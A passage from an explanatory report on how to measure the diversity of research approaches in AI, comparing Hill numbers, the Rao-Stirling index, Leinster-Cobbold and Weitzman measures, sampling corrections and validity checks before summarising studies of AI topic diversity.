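This matters most when a field shrinks. If the duplicated field lost the half it had gained, entropy would fall by 25 per cent and 1 − λ by only 9 per cent. A 9 per cent fall in diversity would sound reassuring even though half of the subdomains had gone. Percentage changes are much easier to interpret for effective numbers. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of diversity, also presents a theorem on why Hill numbers are uniquely suitable as measures of diversity.

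Hill numbers still ignore disparity, so six equally popular designs of neural network score the same as six unrelated approaches.

### The Rao-Stirling index

The Rao-Stirling index adds disparity by using dᵢⱼ, the distance between categories i and j:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, for all pairs in which i and j differ

Rao-Stirling diversity is the average distance between two papers drawn at random, where papers in the same category are at distance 0. The statistician C. R. Rao introduced the formula in 1982 as quadratic entropy, and Stirling proposed it as a general tool for studying diversity in science and technology.

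Suppose that transformers account for 45 per cent of a field's papers, other neural networks for another 45 per cent and symbolic reasoning for 10 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, transformers and other networks are 0.2 apart, and symbolic reasoning is 0.9 from both. Two papers from different categories can come up in either order, so each pair of categories counts twice:

| Pair | Contribution |
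|---|---|
| Transformers and other networks | 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.081 |
| Transformers and symbolic reasoning | 2 × 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Other networks and symbolic reasoning | 2 × 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Rao-Stirling index | 0.243 |

Symbolic reasoning has a tenth of the papers, but pairs that include it contribute two thirds of the index. Stirling counts each pair once, which would halve the index to 0.1215, so values from different studies may not be comparable.

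Stirling doubted that any single index could combine variety, balance and disparity in a uniquely correct way. He therefore added two adjustable exponents:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β

Setting an exponent to 0 turns everything it applies to into 1, which removes distances or shares from the calculation. In the example, the four combinations of 0 and 1 give these results:

| α | β | What the result reflects | Result |
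|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | Variety and balance | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0 | Variety and disparity | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1 | Variety, balance and disparity | 0.243 |

The 6 is the number of pairs, counted in both orders, and 0.585 equals 1 − λ. Values of α and β between 0 and 1 give intermediate weights. Lowering α to 0.5 gives small distances relatively more weight, and the contribution of the pairs that include symbolic reasoning falls from two thirds to just under half. Lowering β to 0.5 instead gives small categories relatively more weight, and the contribution of those pairs rises to 81 per cent. An analyst can try several settings to see whether a trend depends on them.

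Stirling wanted the index to be highest, for given categories and distances, when all shares are equal. He thought his formula met this condition, but that is true only in special cases, such as when all distances are the same. In the example, equal shares of one third give an index of 0.444, while giving symbolic reasoning 47 per cent and each type of network 26.5 per cent raises it to 0.476. This is partly reasonable, because transformers and other networks are close to being one approach. But a fall in the index does not always mean that the shares have become less even.

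A higher index is not automatically better either. Stirling added the expected performance of each option to his diversity term and multiplied the latter by a weight, δ, that expresses how much diversity is worth:

Value = Σ (performanceᵢ × pᵢ) + δ × Δ

Suppose both kinds of network score 1.0 for expected results and symbolic reasoning scores 0.8. With both exponents at 1 and δ at 0.1, the most valuable portfolio contains no symbolic reasoning. Its share rises to 18 per cent if δ is 0.2 and 41 per cent if δ is 1. The formula doesn't determine what δ should be, so two people who accept the same measurements may still disagree about whether a field has become too narrow.

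### Counting similar approaches as less than separate

The Rao-Stirling index has the same drawback as 1 − λ, since it doesn't double when a portfolio does. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, solved this by building similarity into the Hill numbers. They replaced distances with similarities Zᵢⱼ, which are 1 for identical categories and 0 for categories with nothing in common. If distances run from 0 to 1, similarity can simply be 1 minus distance. For each category, one first calculates

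(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

Leinster and Cobbold call this the category's ordinariness. It is the average similarity between a paper in the category and a paper drawn at random from the whole field. The effective number of order q is then

D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

In the example, transformers have an ordinariness of 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82, and so do other networks. The ordinariness of symbolic reasoning is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.19. The average across all papers is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.757, so the effective number of order 2 is 1 ÷ 0.757, or about 1.3. It would be 2.4 if the calculation ignored similarity.

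| Order | Ignoring similarity | Including similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

When all similarities between different categories are 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary Hill number. Any similarity above 0 can only lower the result. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the formula to AI-generated images, states this relationship the wrong way round.

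At order 2, the effective number equals 1 ÷ (1 − Rao-Stirling index) if similarity is 1 minus distance. The two measures therefore rank portfolios' diversity in the same order, but the effective number spreads out high values that the Rao-Stirling index compresses just below 1. Huang, Glänzel and colleagues, in *The comparison of various similarity measurement approaches on interdisciplinary indicators*, calculated both for about 38,000 articles from eight journals and found that the effective number distinguished better between them.

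Including similarity can reverse which of two losses looks worse. Suppose that in the first, symbolic reasoning disappears and its papers split equally between the two kinds of network. In the second, symbolic reasoning keeps its 10 per cent, but everyone who worked on other networks switches to transformers.

| Measure | At the start | Symbolic reasoning disappears | Other networks disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
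| Order 2, ignoring similarity | 2.41 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| Rao-Stirling index | 0.243 | 0.100 | 0.162 |
| Order 2, including similarity | 1.32 | 1.11 | 1.19 |

The ordinary Hill number falls much further when other networks disappear than when symbolic reasoning does, but both measures that use distances fall further when symbolic reasoning disappears. For someone who worries that neural networks share a defect, losing symbolic reasoning is more serious, so an index without disparity would rank the two losses in the wrong order.

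Such reversals also occur in real data. Leinster and Cobbold re-examined a survey of butterflies in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. In one subfamily, the canopy had 3.7 effective species at order 2 and the understorey had 3.2. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the canopy's count fell to 2.4 and the understorey's only to 2.8, because most of the canopy's butterflies belonged to a single genus.

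Including similarity also makes the result less sensitive to arbitrary choices of category. If the analyst keeps adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards separate but gives them a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the order-2 number for the safety papers is 5.0, between the 6.1 for separate categories and the 4.2 for merged ones. With a similarity of 0.9 it is 4.3, so merging them would make little difference. The analyst still has to choose the similarities, and Leinster and Cobbold concede that there is no standard way to do this. They argue that diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about, and that leaving similarity out amounts to assuming that different categories have nothing in common.

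### Weitzman's tree

The economist Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, proposed a measure that uses distances but no shares. It is useful for asking what would be lost if an approach died out. The diversity V of a set S is

V(S) = the highest value, over all members i, of V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)

where d(i, S without i) is the distance from i to its nearest relative among the other members. The formula defines the diversity of three approaches in terms of the diversity of two, and that of two in terms of one. The analyst has to choose a starting value for a single approach.

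Transformers alone have a diversity of 1, the starting value. Symbolic reasoning adds 0.9, and other networks add only 0.2 because they are so close to transformers, which brings the total to 2.1. Losing symbolic reasoning would reduce it to 1.2, and losing other networks would reduce it to 1.9. The measure ignores balance, so these figures would be the same whether symbolic reasoning had 40 per cent of the papers or just one paper.

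One can draw the result as a family tree whose branch lengths add up to V. *What to Preserve* (Weitzman, 1993) draws such a tree for the world's fifteen crane species, using genetic distances. The black crowned and grey crowned cranes are 86 units apart but at least 336 from every other species. The Eurasian and hooded cranes are only 7 apart. Losing the hooded crane would therefore reduce diversity only slightly, while losing both crowned cranes would reduce it much more by removing a long branch.

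Weitzman also gave each species a probability of extinction over 50 years and calculated how much expected diversity would increase if that probability fell slightly. The whooping crane was one of the two most endangered species, with a probability of 35 per cent, but it scored low because it has several close relatives. Of the crowned cranes, the black had a 19 per cent probability and the grey 6 per cent. If the same reduction in risk costs the same for either, it is better to help the grey, because that does more to ensure that at least one survives. The same reasoning could apply to two similar minority approaches in AI when the aim is to preserve at least one. But the costs may differ, because removing the last few risks to a nearly secure species or approach may be expensive.

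Trees suit species better than research. Stirling objects that technologies are related in complex webs, which can't be reduced to separate branches. A hybrid such as AlphaGo would belong on two branches. When the distances don't fit a tree, the formula still produces a number, but the tree only approximates the relationships.

### Diversity within and between organisations

A field can contain several approaches because each organisation pursues many of them or because different organisations pursue different ones. Ecologists distinguish the equivalent cases for species by splitting total diversity (gamma) into the average diversity within habitats (alpha) and the difference between habitats (beta). The same split can be applied to research by treating approaches as species and organisations as habitats.

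To find the total, one applies the measure to all organisations' papers pooled together, as Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, does for ecological communities. At order 1, the average within organisations comes from calculating each organisation's entropy, averaging these entropies in proportion to the organisations' sizes, and converting the average to an effective number. The between-organisation number is the total divided by the average within:

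total = within × between

The between-organisation number is 1 if all organisations have identical portfolios. If the organisations are equally large and their portfolios have nothing in common, it equals the number of organisations. The table shows three ways four equally large laboratories could divide their work.

| Arrangement | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory has its own approach | 1 | 4 | 4 |
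| Each laboratory divides its work equally among the same four approaches | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Each laboratory divides its work equally between the same two approaches | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Four laboratories can pursue four approaches in total either by each taking a different one or by all working on the same four, but the risks differ. With one approach per laboratory, an approach can vanish when a laboratory closes. When every laboratory pursues all four, each approach can survive a closure, but the laboratories may all drop the same one if they respond to the same results or pressures.

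Suppose that the laboratories begin with one approach each and end up dividing their work between the same two. Each laboratory has become twice as diverse, but the field has lost half of its diversity. Neither surveys of individual laboratories nor an average of their scores would show this loss.

The reverse error is also possible. Huang and colleagues found that pooling all of a journal's articles could greatly exaggerate how interdisciplinary it was, especially if it covered many fields. *Nature* publishes work from many disciplines, but its individual articles draw on fewer of them. An AI conference could likewise score high on diversity because its specialised papers cover many approaches, even if each paper combines few of them.

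Raw indices are especially misleading for this comparison. Jost imagined two equally large bird communities, in Costa Rica and Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none shared. The average community has half of the total diversity, and effective numbers give this answer at every order. Dividing the average raw entropy by the total raw entropy gives 85 per cent, and using 1 − λ gives 99 per cent, as though the two communities were almost identical.

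Organisations also differ in size. If one publishes 900 papers, all on deep learning, and another publishes 100, divided equally among four other approaches, then at order 1 the within number is 1.15, the between number 1.38 and the total 1.59. The between number is far below 2, although the organisations have no approaches in common, because one is so small. Jost advises against using 1 − λ for this split when sizes are unequal, because there are several ways to calculate the average and none has all the desirable properties. Order 1 is safer for a field dominated by a few large laboratories.

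Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, argue that scores for individual units provide the most useful information. One score measures how much a unit's members contribute, on average, to total diversity. At order 1, it is 40 for papers from the small organisation and 1.1 for those from the large one. Another measures redundancy, the extent to which other units contain the same things. The small organisation has the minimum score of 1, so if it closed, nobody would work on its four approaches. Their formulas can also account for similarities between categories. However, ecologists have not agreed on a single definition of between-unit diversity, and Reeve and colleagues reject Jost's requirement that within-unit and between-unit diversity should fully determine the total.

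### Which measure suits which question

The right measure depends on the kind of convergence that someone fears.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How many approaches does anyone still pursue? | Category count (order 0) |
| How many approaches have a substantial share of the work? | Effective number of order 1 |
| Has one approach come to dominate? | Effective number of order 2, or the largest share |
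| Is effort becoming less even across a fixed list of approaches? | Gini coefficient |
| Is the field converging on approaches that resemble one another? | Leinster-Cobbold number or Rao-Stirling index |
| Which approach would be the greatest loss? | Weitzman's measure |
| Are organisations becoming more alike? | Between-organisation diversity |

For a trend over time, the Leinster-Cobbold number is usually better than the Rao-Stirling index because its percentage changes are easier to interpret. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting it for all values of q, since the diversity ranking of two portfolios can reverse as q rises. In practice, the values at q = 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually show the shape of the curve.

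Some researchers prefer to report variety, balance and disparity separately. Leydesdorff does this with three measures that each run from 0 to 1. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact* also analyses the three separately, and partly attributes the conflicting results of earlier studies to the assumption that interdisciplinarity is a single property. Separate figures make it easier to find out why a combined index fell, because the loss of a distinctive approach can lower the index by the same amount as the growth of an already dominant one.

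To check for premature lock-in, an analyst could calculate the Leinster-Cobbold number of order 2 and Weitzman's measure, using the same distances for both. Weitzman's measure should include only approaches with some minimum amount of current work, so that one stray paper isn't enough to count an approach. If the Leinster-Cobbold number falls while Weitzman's measure stays the same, the dominant approach has probably grown but researchers are still developing the alternatives. If Weitzman's measure falls too, at least one alternative has dropped below the minimum, and the size of the fall indicates how distinctive the lost alternatives were.

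## Checking that a change in the numbers is real

A fall in a diversity index is evidence of narrowing only if nothing but researchers' choices can explain it. An index can also change because the number of papers grows, authors rename old ideas, or databases add journals, even if researchers divide their effort as before.

### Larger samples contain more approaches

Suppose that 1 per cent of a field's papers use a particular approach. The probability that none of 50 randomly chosen papers uses it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For 500 papers, it is less than 1 per cent. An analyst who compares a year with 50 papers to a later year with 500 may therefore conclude that researchers have taken up new approaches when those approaches were already in use.

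The table shows average results for random samples from a field where ten approaches each have 9 per cent of the papers and ten others each have 1 per cent.

| Effective number | 50 papers | 500 papers | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (category count) | 13.9 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Order 1 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Order 2 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |

When the sample grows from 50 to 500 papers, the category count rises by 43 per cent and the order-2 number by 19 per cent. In *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) note that small samples bias all these measures downwards, but less so at higher orders. They recommend reporting at least orders 0, 1 and 2.

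Growth of this kind usually hides narrowing. A false narrowing would appear if the corpus shrank, for instance because companies stopped publishing. To test for either effect, an analyst can shuffle the papers' dates while keeping the number of papers in each year the same. Every year is then a random sample of the whole corpus, so any remaining trend comes from sample size alone. With thousands of papers a year and a few dozen approaches, there should be almost no trend. The bias matters more for small fields, single laboratories and very fine categories.

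### Rarefaction and coverage

Rarefaction removes the effect of sample size by comparing equal numbers of papers. If the smallest year has 200 papers, the analyst draws 200 at random from every other year, calculates the index, and averages the results over many draws. For the category count, a formula gives nearly the same answer when the corpus is large. The expected number of categories in m random papers is Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^m], where pᵢ is category i's share of the papers and each term is the probability that category i appears at least once.

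A more diverse field needs a larger sample to represent it, so samples of equal size may not be equally complete. *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) therefore compares samples with the same coverage, the share of the population that belongs to categories already found. If s₁ categories occur exactly once in a sample of n items, the simplest estimate of its coverage is 1 − s₁/n, which *On species richness and rarefaction* calls the Good-Turing estimate. Many such categories suggest that the next item will probably belong to a new one.

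One of Chao and Jost's examples compares beetles from an old-growth forest site and a regrown one. The regrown site yielded 976 beetles, 70 of them the only one of their species in the sample, so its coverage was about 93 per cent. The old-growth site yielded 237 beetles, 84 of them the only one of their species, so its coverage was about 65 per cent. The following comparison uses the species frequencies that Chao and Jost list.

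| Basis of comparison | Species, regrown forest | Species, old growth |
|---|---|---|
| All beetles | 140 | 112 |
| 237 beetles from each site | 70 | 112 |
| 65 per cent coverage at each site | about 31 | 112 |

The old-growth forest has 1.6 times as many beetle species as the regrown forest in samples of equal size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage, although the raw data show more species in the regrown forest. Reaching 65 per cent coverage takes only about 56 beetles in the regrown forest, because a few species are so common there. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree likewise argue that Hill numbers from samples of equal coverage are more robust than those from traditional rarefaction.

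A sample with high coverage can still miss most of the minority approaches. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* gives an example with three species that make up 50, 30 and 15 per cent of all individuals and a hundred others that make up 0.05 per cent each. A sample containing only the three common species would have 95 per cent coverage but miss the other hundred. A search for neglected alternatives to deep learning could miss most of them in the same way.

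Misclassified papers can also distort the estimate, since a single error can create a category that occurs only once. Microbiologists face a similar problem with genetic sequencing errors, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* adjusts the data before comparing samples. It also describes extrapolating from a small sample instead of cutting a large one down, but limits this to two or three times the size of the smallest sample when estimating the number of categories.

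Rarefaction also slightly changes what is measured. If a field publishes ten times as many papers as before, the extra papers may include the only work on some new approach, and discarding them to equalise the samples would hide that work. The raw count includes every approach that anyone pursues, whereas rarefaction measures how varied a typical set of 200 papers is. Both are useful when an analyst has nearly all of a field's papers.

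### Growing and changing vocabularies

Keyword-based measures are especially sensitive to a field's growth, because authors use a few words often and many words rarely. Suppose a field changes only in size, so that every year 100 keywords each appear in 1 per cent of papers and another 1,000 each appear in 0.01 per cent.

| Measure | 500 papers | 50,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Different keywords | 148 | 1,093 |
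| Different keywords divided by all keyword uses | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Gini coefficient of the keywords found | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Effective number of order 2 | 99 | 121 |

The number of different keywords rises sevenfold, which looks like a large increase in ideas. The ratio in the second row falls by more than 90 per cent. *Measuring the diversity of data and metadata in digital libraries* (2023) calls this the type-token ratio, a traditional measure of how varied a text's vocabulary is. The Gini coefficient more than doubles because the larger corpus adds hundreds of rare keywords, which make the common ones look dominant by comparison. Only the order-2 number stays fairly close to its true value of 121 throughout.

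A Gini coefficient based on a fixed list of categories has the opposite problem. If 100 topics are equally popular, chance alone makes some look bigger than others, and the coefficient is about 0.18 for 1,000 papers and about 0.02 for 100,000. Growth in the corpus can therefore make effort look more evenly spread if the list stays the same, or less evenly spread if the list grows too.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, calculated a Gini coefficient for each year's keywords in 7.2 million computer science papers. They repeated the calculation with 5, 10 and 15 keywords per abstract, which tests whether the number of keywords affects the result, but not whether the field's growth does. Using equal samples from each year and a single list of keywords would test for the effect of growth. The coefficient hardly moved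 for decades while the field grew, though, so growth is unlikely to explain all of its rise after 2017.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to meet as a field grows. Lu and colleagues counted a noun as a stable idea if it appeared in at least 10 papers in two consecutive years. A noun that appears in one paper in 10,000 would miss that threshold in a field with 50,000 papers a year, where it appears in 5, but meet it in a field with 200,000, where it appears in 20. A threshold defined as a share of papers would avoid this.

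New names for old methods can look like a change of approach. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. The most popular topic in the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network. It gradually declined, while topics such as deep neural networks and convolutional neural networks rose rapidly from about 2012. Unless the analyst groups these topics together, the decline of the older term will partly hide how long neural networks have been popular.

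Fashionable wording can also make research look less diverse than it is. If many kinds of papers start to mention large language models in their abstracts, a diversity index based on keywords will fall even if their methods still differ. To check for this, analysts can ask specialists which terms described each approach in each period, merge the synonyms and recalculate the index. The specialists should also read a sample of the papers that use the fashionable term to see how many use the method.

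### Categories that fit one period better than another

A topic model learns its categories from the papers it is trained on, and most AI papers are recent, so it may distinguish finely between current methods and lump older ones together. Suppose researchers once divided their papers equally among six kinds of symbolic program and now divide them equally among ten designs of neural network. A model trained mainly on recent papers might have ten topics for neural networks and one for symbolic programs, so the effective number of topics would rise from 1 to 10. The number would instead fall from 6 to 1 if the model were trained mainly on old papers and had six topics for symbolic programs and one for neural networks.

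Analysts often check a topic model by changing the number of topics, and Zhou and colleagues got similar results with 100, 150 and 200. But this does little to test whether the age of the papers affects the trend, because every version of the model is fitted to the same papers. A better test is to fit one model to equal numbers of papers from each period, another to old papers only and a third to recent papers only. If the direction of the trend depends on the model, the analyst needs definitions of the approaches from outside the corpus.

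### Changes in what the database contains

The mix of publications can change even if each kind stays the same. In Zhou and colleagues' corpus, the number of journal papers grew 18-fold between 1990 and 2021, while the number of conference papers grew 8-fold. Journals had more papers on fuzzy logic and expert systems, and conferences had more on robotics and deep learning.

Suppose that symbolic methods account for 80 per cent of journal papers and 20 per cent of conference papers, and deep learning accounts for the rest. If there are as many journal papers as conference papers, each approach has half the total and the order-2 number is 2. After 18-fold growth in journal papers and 8-fold growth in conference papers, symbolic methods have 62 per cent of the total and the number has fallen to 1.9, although the mix within journals and within conferences has not changed. Calculating the number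 separately for journals and conferences would show this.

Databases also add sources over time, so measured diversity can change even when the research has not. The usual remedy is to follow only venues that the database covered throughout the period, but this misses new venues and favours those that survived. Lists of leading venues can have the same bias towards survivors. Zhou and colleagues chose their conferences and journals from lists of recommended or established venues, which may leave out journals that closed after the approach they covered was abandoned. The past would then look less diverse than it was, and a later narrowing would be harder to see. Repeating the analysis in a second database, and adding defunct journals where possible, would give a better idea of the error.

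Analysts should also report absolute numbers alongside shares. If a field grows eightfold, as the number of conference papers in Zhou and colleagues' corpus did, an approach's share can fall by seven eighths while it still produces as many papers a year as before. Counts of papers and active researchers help distinguish such an approach from one that people are leaving.

### Do the measures agree, and do they measure the right thing?

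An index may be unsuitable even with a perfect corpus. Its reliability is how closely it agrees with other measures that should give the same answer. Its construct validity is how well it captures what the analyst means by diversity, which here is diversity of approach. Its predictive validity is how well it forecasts something that matters, such as later stagnation. A reliable index can still lack either kind of validity. For example, several indices based on application topics could agree with one another and all miss a convergence on deep learning.

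Most of the evidence on reliability comes from research on interdisciplinarity, where analysts use many of the same indices to measure how far work draws on several disciplines. In *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, Wang and Schneider (2018) applied 16 measures, in 23 versions, to articles from 2010 in 224 subject categories of the Web of Science, a large citation database. Most of the measures were based on how the articles' references are spread across those categories.

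Shannon entropy correlated perfectly with a modified version called the Brillouin index, but the two formulas are so similar that this is hardly independent confirmation. The choice of distances mattered much more. Two versions of the Rao-Stirling index had a correlation of only 0.18, although both averaged the scores of individual articles. One treated two subject categories as close if they cited the same categories, and the other if they cited each other. The second method put most distances between 0.95 and 1, so that version of the index reflected little about disparity and behaved rather like 1 − λ.

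Even measures that agreed overall could disagree badly about a single field. Two of them treated categories as close if they cited the same categories, but one averaged the articles' scores and the other pooled all the articles' references. The two had a correlation of 0.91, yet averaging made mathematics the 221st most interdisciplinary category and pooling made it the 79th. Wang and Schneider called such inconsistencies a serious breach of construct validity and recommended that policy studies stop using the current measures.

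Results can depend on the kind of record used as well as the formula. Adams, Loach and Szomszor (2016), in *Digital Research Report*, compared indicators of interdisciplinarity for the research-technology company Digital Science. The indicators came from the text of grant applications, the text of papers, the publications those papers cited and the authors' departments, according to *Interdisciplinary Research* (2016), a notice by RCUK, the UK's public research councils, which sponsored the work. The indicators gave seriously inconsistent results even for the same disciplines and countries. Adams and colleagues concluded that the records analysts use may not reflect the research activity they think they are studying.

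Digital Science's *New Digital Research Report* (2016) recommends using quantitative indicators only to check consistency, within a framework that states the analyst's expectations in advance. A related study by the publisher Elsevier shows why such expectations help. Rafols (2021), in *‘Measuring’ interdisciplinarity*, reports that the study ranked China and Brazil as more interdisciplinary than the UK and the US, and attributes this result to unconventional citation habits. If authors from countries with different citation habits enter a field, its citation-based diversity could change for the same reason.

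Comparing indicators cannot show which is right, so researchers at Georgia Tech looked for evidence outside the publication record. In *Validating Measures of Interdisciplinarity*, Carley, Porter and colleagues (2011) drew on five years of observation in two biomedical engineering laboratories. Nancy Nersessian, one of the researchers, had documented how laboratory members combined ideas from biology and engineering to build experimental devices. The team planned to identify when and how this integration happened, then check whether papers' references, wording and authorship reflected it. *Validating indicators of interdisciplinarity* (2013) later compared such observations with the papers of one well-established researcher. A study like this can show how an indicator goes wrong, but one researcher's papers are too little evidence to estimate how often that happens across a field.

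### What carries over to a field's portfolio

Some of these objections apply only to interdisciplinarity. Wang and Schneider argue that high diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for interdisciplinary research, because such research must integrate knowledge, not just draw on many sources. But a field that divides its papers between deep learning and symbolic reasoning has a diverse portfolio even if nobody combines the two.

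The problems with distances, categories and sources still arise when the categories are approaches instead of disciplines, because the Rao-Stirling index needs distances in both cases. Pooled and averaged scores also still differ, but pooling is correct for a field's portfolio because the question is how many approaches the field as a whole is pursuing.

Wang and Schneider's rankings compare many fields in one year, so they are less relevant to trends. Two measures that disagree about whether mathematics is diverse may still agree that it has become less diverse. In Klinger and colleagues' AI data, for example, a balance measure and the Rao-Stirling index followed very similar paths, although Weitzman's measure levelled off earlier. This is moderately good evidence of reliability, but all three measures used topics from the same corpus, so faults in it could affect them all.

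Construct validity needs a separate test. An analyst could ask researchers to classify their own work and compare their answers with the index. *Are bibliometric measures consistent with scientists' perceptions?* set out to make this comparison for interdisciplinarity at a Japanese research institute. An analyst could also plant a known change in the data, for example by taking one year's papers, replacing half of those on symbolic reasoning with deep-learning papers on the same subjects, and recalculating the index. If the index hardly changes, it is measuring subject matter and would miss a real convergence of methods. A measure could pass every other test and still be useless as a warning, so its predictive validity has to be tested on past cases where the outcome is known.

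Analysts often report a confidence interval instead of running such tests. Chao and colleagues developed a method for Hill numbers that uses bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data and seeing how much the result varies. The interval accounts for random variation but not for a missing journal or a bad category, so with a million papers it may be very narrow and still be centered on the wrong value.

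Before accepting that a field has narrowed, a reader should ask for at least these checks:

1. The authors list their categories and report effective numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2, both for all papers and for samples of equal size or coverage.
2. The trend has the same direction when the categories come from old papers, recent papers and an equal mixture.
3. It also appears within a stable set of venues and in a second kind of record, such as grants or researchers' careers.
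4. If the index uses distances, the trend appears with at least two ways of calculating them, and the distances are not nearly all the same.
5. The authors give the number of papers and active researchers for each approach as well as its share.
6. Specialists have checked the labels on a random sample from every period, and the errors do not increasingly favour the dominant approach.

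## What the measurements show for AI research as a whole

AI research topics became more diverse as deep learning spread, but this growth stopped around 2017. Computer science as a whole has since shifted towards AI, and its papers have become more alike. None of this shows directly whether AI researchers now use fewer approaches, because the main studies sort papers by topic or compare their vocabulary.

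### Topic diversity rose and then levelled off

Klinger and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of AI research. They started with almost 89,000 arXiv papers whose authors had chosen one of four AI categories, then added papers from other categories that used AI terms unusually often. They measured how these papers were spread across 557 topics, using three diversity measures with three versions of each.

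| Measure | Versions |
|---|---|
| Balance | Herfindahl index of all topics; Herfindahl index of each paper's main topic; Shannon entropy |
| Weitzman's measure | Three ways of calculating the distances between topics |
| Rao-Stirling index | All topics, with two kinds of distance; each paper's main topic, with one |

The balance measures and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Most versions of Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. One version kept rising until it dropped in 2020, but the data for that year stop in August, and a partial year contains fewer topics.

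Diversity grew while deep learning was taking over. Topics typical of computer vision, language processing, security and the social uses of AI gained share in those years, while topics typical of symbolic AI lost it. Statistical methods other than deep learning declined slightly from the mid-2010s. Researchers seem to have applied one successful approach to many new subjects, which would raise the diversity of topics even as the diversity of approaches fell.

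The size of the changes is unclear because Klinger and colleagues rescaled each series by its own average and spread to put all nine on a common scale. On that scale, a rise from 50 to 55 effective topics looks the same as a rise from 50 to 100.

The timing is more secure, because they checked it in three ways. First, they widened the definition of AI to include papers that cited, or were cited by, a sample of 10,000 papers in the collection. Second, they replaced topSBM with the older topic model LDA on a sample of 50,000 papers. Third, they fitted LDA to 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, so that recent papers could not dominate the topics and years with more papers could not seem more diverse because of their size. They ran each test twenty times, using between 200 and 400 topics. Diversity generally rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated, or declined in some versions.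 Weitzman's measure again gave different results in some cases.

This is fairly good evidence that topic diversity stopped growing, but weak evidence that it fell. Klinger and colleagues wrote only that it had stagnated and perhaps begun to decline. They also found that topics had moved closer together. In a network that linked topics appearing in the same papers, the average path between two topics shortened from 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020. However, 60 per cent of their papers date from after 2018, and a larger set of papers contains more links, so the growth in papers alone could have shortened the paths.

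Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. They also noted that some diversity may have little use, for instance if researchers keep an old method only because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one. The most serious limit today is that their data stop more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

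### The surge in language models

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) cover the later period in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They collected 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and computer vision. They extracted keywords, merged variants, and counted the papers for each term. The shares below are their counts divided by the total number of papers in the same year.

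| Topic | Earlier papers | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 340 (2022) | under 4% | 3,720 | 19% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 1.5% | 2,101 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 5.6% | 1,202 | 6.1% |

Diffusion models generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, and reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good actions. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast the sudden surges in research on language and diffusion models with the steady growth of research on reinforcement learning. Most of that steady growth came from the conferences getting larger, since reinforcement learning papers increased almost ninefold while the total number of papers increased eightfold.

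Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is consolidating around fewer themes, especially at ACL, the language-processing conference, where the five largest topics have a growing share of papers. But they did not calculate a diversity index, and the surges alone don't show that the field has become concentrated. If language models and diffusion models were separate categories with 19 and 11 per cent of the papers, the effective number of topics at order 2 could still be as high as 21, depending on how the other papers were spread across topics.

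Keyword counts also become less informative as a method becomes universal, because authors have little reason to list a method that readers will assume. The keyword "transformer" grew only modestly, although most of the language models that came to dominate these conferences are transformers. Competing methods are easier to detect because their authors need to name them. State-space models, which process long texts with less computation than transformers do, went from 3 papers in 2023 to 42 in 2025, but that is still only about 0.2 per cent of the papers.

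Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. Their rule flags a topic that is recent, growing fast, present at three or more of the conferences and still small. Using data up to 2022, it flagged 71 of 223 topics, and 19 of those had at least tripled their annual paper count by 2025. Eleven unflagged topics also did. A flagged topic was therefore twice as likely to surge as an average one (27 against 13.5 per cent). But the total number of papers more than doubled over the same years, so a topic could triple its count while increasing its share by only a third. The rule may help people find promising alternatives early, but it gives little indication of whether those alternatives will displace anything.

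### Companies and leading universities

Klinger and colleagues suspected that companies were making AI research narrower. Companies accounted for about 10 per cent of organisations' appearances on AI papers, ten times their share in other arXiv research. To compare samples of equal size, the team repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the measures.

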